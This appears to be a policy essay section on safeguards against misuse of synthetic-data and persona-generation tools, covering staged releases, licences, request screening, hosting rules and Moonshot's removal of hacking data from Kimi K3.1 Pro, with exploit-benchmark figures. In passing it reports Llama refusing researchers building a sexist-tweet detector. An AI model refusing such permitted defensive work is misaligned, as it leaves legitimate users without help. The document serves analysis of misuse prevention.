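Many researchers already withhold some of their materials. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (2025) reviewed 81 articles on using models to invent people and found that 50 shared at least one of their personas, data, instructions or code. Concern about misuse may not explain why the other 31 shared none, since researchers also keep work private for commercial reasons or because preparing it for release takes time.

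### Tencent's staged release of Persona Hub

Persona Hub, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, is a collection of about a billion short descriptions of people, such as a linguist or a nurse at a children's hospital. Adding one to an instruction makes a teacher model write from that person's point of view, which makes the data more varied. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Chan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the researchers created these descriptions by having a model infer who might read or write a given web page, then who might be close to that person.

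"Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas" came out in June 2024 with 200,000 of its personas, about one in 5,000, and 175,000 synthetic examples. The researchers said they were open to releasing more "when we can better assess the potential risks and concerns".

Chan and colleagues stressed the risk to leading AI companies more than the risk to the public. Someone could use the personas to put a huge variety of questions to a leading model, then train a rival on the answers. Chan and colleagues showed part of this by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.07 million synthetic mathematics problems. It scored 64.9 per cent on a test of competition mathematics, about level with a version of GPT-4 Turbo from earlier that year. They wrote much less about fake news, but warned that personas would vary the style of machine-written text and make it harder to recognise.

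Tencent AI Lab withheld 99.98 per cent of its personas but left most of the method public. The paper explained how to build personas, and eight days after the first release the lab added software to the project's code page, *Persona Hub* (2024), for generating data from them with GPT-4o or an open-weight model. The mathematics experiment had used only 1.09 million personas, with one problem for each. Someone with the 200,000 public personas could generate five or six problems from each and get a dataset of the same size, though probably a less varied one.

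In February 2025, within eight months of the first release, Tencent added 370 million "elite" personas, labelled by field of expertise. These made up more than a third of the collection. Some of the new descriptions name real people, so the second release also raised a privacy problem.

Other groups have since made personas easy to get. Greco and colleagues report that NVIDIA's ten regional collections had 410,000 downloads by August 2026, and that the company has published the whole pipeline used to make them. *MetaPersona* (2026) describes a method that costs less than 50 cents per task, however many personas the user wants. These sources differ from Persona Hub, since NVIDIA bases its personas on census statistics, but a propagandist who needs varied fake profiles could use any of them. Paglieri and colleagues name bots and disinformation campaigns as possible misuses of such tools.

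The first stage was still useful to some legitimate users. *Polypersona* (2025), a study of synthetic survey answers, started from the 200,000 personas but used only several thousand because of limited computing power. Nobody has shown that the eight-month wait delayed a harmful actor. Staged release works best if the developer looks for misuse during the wait and publishes what it finds, so that others can judge whether waiting was worthwhile.

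### Research-only releases and access on request

*Synthia* (2025) restricted its release to protect privacy. Its personas come from public posts on the social network Bluesky. The researchers removed names and contact details, replaced account identifiers and made the times of posts less precise, then released the data and models under a research-only licence. They also promised to delete data if privacy problems emerged. Deletion would not affect copies already downloaded, whereas removing names before release protects people in every copy. None of these measures would hinder a propagandist willing to ignore the licence.

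*MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, of which its makers released a selected million for research. The smaller release was not necessarily a precaution, since a million records are also easier to download and work with.

Authors can go further and release data or code only to people they have approved. This should stop anonymous opportunists but may not stop a well-organised group. Russian influence operations have already set up a fake think tank and a research organisation with real employees, and either could send a plausible application. Approved users can also share what they receive. In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of LLaMA, the model behind Alpaca, only to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

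When access is by request, legitimate users have to wait. Those without a university or well-known employer may be turned away, and they are often the under-resourced practitioners whom easier methods are supposed to help. Access by request therefore works better for a small collection of abusive comments, which a few specialists need, than for a general toolkit.

### Licences and community rules

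Some licences let anyone use a model except for listed harmful purposes. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2023) discusses one family of them, Responsible AI Licenses, as a response to fears of misuse. Such a licence gives the model's owner grounds to sue, but the owner has to find out about the misuse and know whom to sue. The licence might deter a surveillance company that sells openly in a country with working courts, but it is unlikely to deter a scam gang that already risks prison.

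Hospital researchers avoided using GPT-4 as a teacher because OpenAI's terms restrict how its models' outputs can be used, while several Chinese companies allegedly broke such restrictions on a vast scale. A vague ban on harmful use could similarly deter a careful hospital but stop few criminals.

Many licences do not try to prevent misuse. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the special conditions in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 concern separate agreements and branding for larger businesses. They do not apply to internal use, so an agency that ran the model privately would not have to meet them.

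Communities of developers can also agree on their own rules. Pistilli and colleagues argue that ethical charters for AI are often too vague to work because they state principles without explaining how to meet them. They think a charter is more useful when a project's members write it specifically for that project at the start. Even then, a project cannot discipline a stranger who downloads its code and breaks the charter, as a company could discipline an employee.

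Authors can refuse to help people who want to use their software for harm, as the leaders of an open-source deepfake project did with would-be pornographers. Refusing has almost no effect on legitimate users and may stop people who cannot use the software without help. However, the only evidence that it stops them is the leaders' own impression, and a chatbot can now answer many of the questions people used to ask on forums.

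### Screening requests, checking data and keeping records

Authors who run a tool on their own servers can use a filter to block harmful tasks. If they publish the code, users can delete the filter, as some of the deepfake developers pointed out.

Even on a private server, many requests would be hard to judge. A censor who wants to find posts about a banned subject needs ordinary posts labelled by topic, and a political scientist might ask for the same data. Refusing every doubtful request would also hurt defenders, such as the researchers who got refusals from Llama when they wanted help with detecting sexist tweets. Screening is therefore most useful against requests whose purpose is plain from their wording, such as a request for messages that trick people into giving up their passwords, although some of those will come from people building spam filters.

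Authors can also check generated data before they release them. *HACHIMI* (2026) describes a million invented students, intended for research on education. It filtered out offensive text and anything that looked like a telephone number, email or web address, and cautioned against using the data for surveillance, profiling or decisions about real students. The filters deal with accidental problems in the data, but the only safeguard against deliberate misuse is the caution, which is not binding.

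Records of how a dataset was made help careful users and hosting sites check it. NVIDIA's toolkit can upload such a record automatically with each dataset. This takes the author little effort, but people with harmful aims can leave the record out. Greco and colleagues also point out that others can reload the record, revise it and run it again. That is useful in science, but it would also let people use the record of a harmful dataset to make more harmful data. People who release sensitive data could publish their sources and checks without the full settings.

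### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, after noticing that its model became better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

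It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choice, with the usual protections on. The scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
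| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, the gap between the model's two versions. Comparing K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, Kimi K3, does not isolate this effect, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more late-stage training. Without the removal, that extra training would have raised the score by 57 points, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain.

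A likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep its model good at programming. If so, removing data will do least to reduce harms that depend on ordinary abilities. For example, a model that can write friendly customer emails can also write friendly scam emails. Removing data might do more where the harm depends on specialised facts that appear in few places outside the removed data.

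The drop matters more when judged by marginal risk. With the hacking data, K3.1 Pro would have outscored DeepSeek's open model by almost 5 points, giving attackers something they could not already download. As released, it scored almost 5 points lower than DeepSeek's model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it aimed to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, removing the data was worthwhile, even though a model that solves 81 per cent of such tasks is still a capable hacking tool.

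One case leaves a lot open:

- Moonshot compared two versions of one model on one test. Other models, or a stricter choice of what to remove, might give a larger drop.
- Most of the tasks were within reach of both versions. The gap could be wider on harder ones.
- The comparison does not show how easily somebody could train the skill back in. Easier synthetic-data methods are relevant here, because another model could write the missing examples.
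- It does not show what defenders lost. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software for flaws, and the removal probably weakened that ability too.

Researchers who publish a synthetic-data method can leave harmful material out of any dataset or student model they release. This safeguard doesn't extend to a toolkit, which has no such examples to remove because its users decide what to generate.

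### Who can act when someone intends harm?

Three parties besides the builder contribute to a student model, and each has a different view of what the builder is doing.

| Party | When it can act | What it can see | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the method | Before publication | Possible uses, but no actual user | Any use of what is already public |
| Provider of a hosted teacher model | While someone generates data | Requests, accounts and payments | Work done with an open-weight teacher |
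| Site that hosts the result | Once someone uploads a dataset or model | Its name, description and contents | Private models and copies already downloaded |

The provider is usually best placed to act when someone intends harm, because it can see requests as they arrive and close an account before the dataset is complete. It can also notice patterns across requests, such as the thousands of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation allegations, which a researcher who published a distillation method could never have seen. Providers should therefore watch for large-scale generation as well as refuse obviously harmful requests.

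How well providers do this is uncertain even for very serious harms. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy West Point, points out that whether a model has dangerous knowledge is a separate question from whether it would give that knowledge to a terrorist. The article found no apparent plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to people who ask for help with an attack.

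The provider's advantage disappears when the teacher is an open-weight model. Much like the author of a method, the model's developer makes one decision before release and has no control afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

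A hosting site sees less of how a model or dataset was made but may have better evidence of its purpose. Many deepfake image models had labels that made their purpose clear, yet large numbers stayed online even though they broke the sites' rules. Removing them would have made them harder for newcomers to find, though people who already had copies would still have them. Hosts can reasonably be expected to enforce their rules and answer complaints quickly. But they cannot infer much about purpose from a dataset of political posts labeled by topic, and they never see a model that a government keeps on its own computers.

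If someone generates data with a downloaded teacher model and keeps the student model private, neither a provider nor a host can stop them. Only banks, email services, social media companies and the police still have a chance to stop them when they use the model, and the police may be running it themselves if a state is using it to watch its own critics.

The method's author cannot identify such a person either, but is the only one of the three whose decision can affect them. That decision matters most when the release would remove the last step an unskilled user could not manage alone. In that case, the author could run the tool as a screened service for a few months before publishing the code. During that time, the author would see what people asked for, and legitimate users could still build models unless they were unable to share their data.
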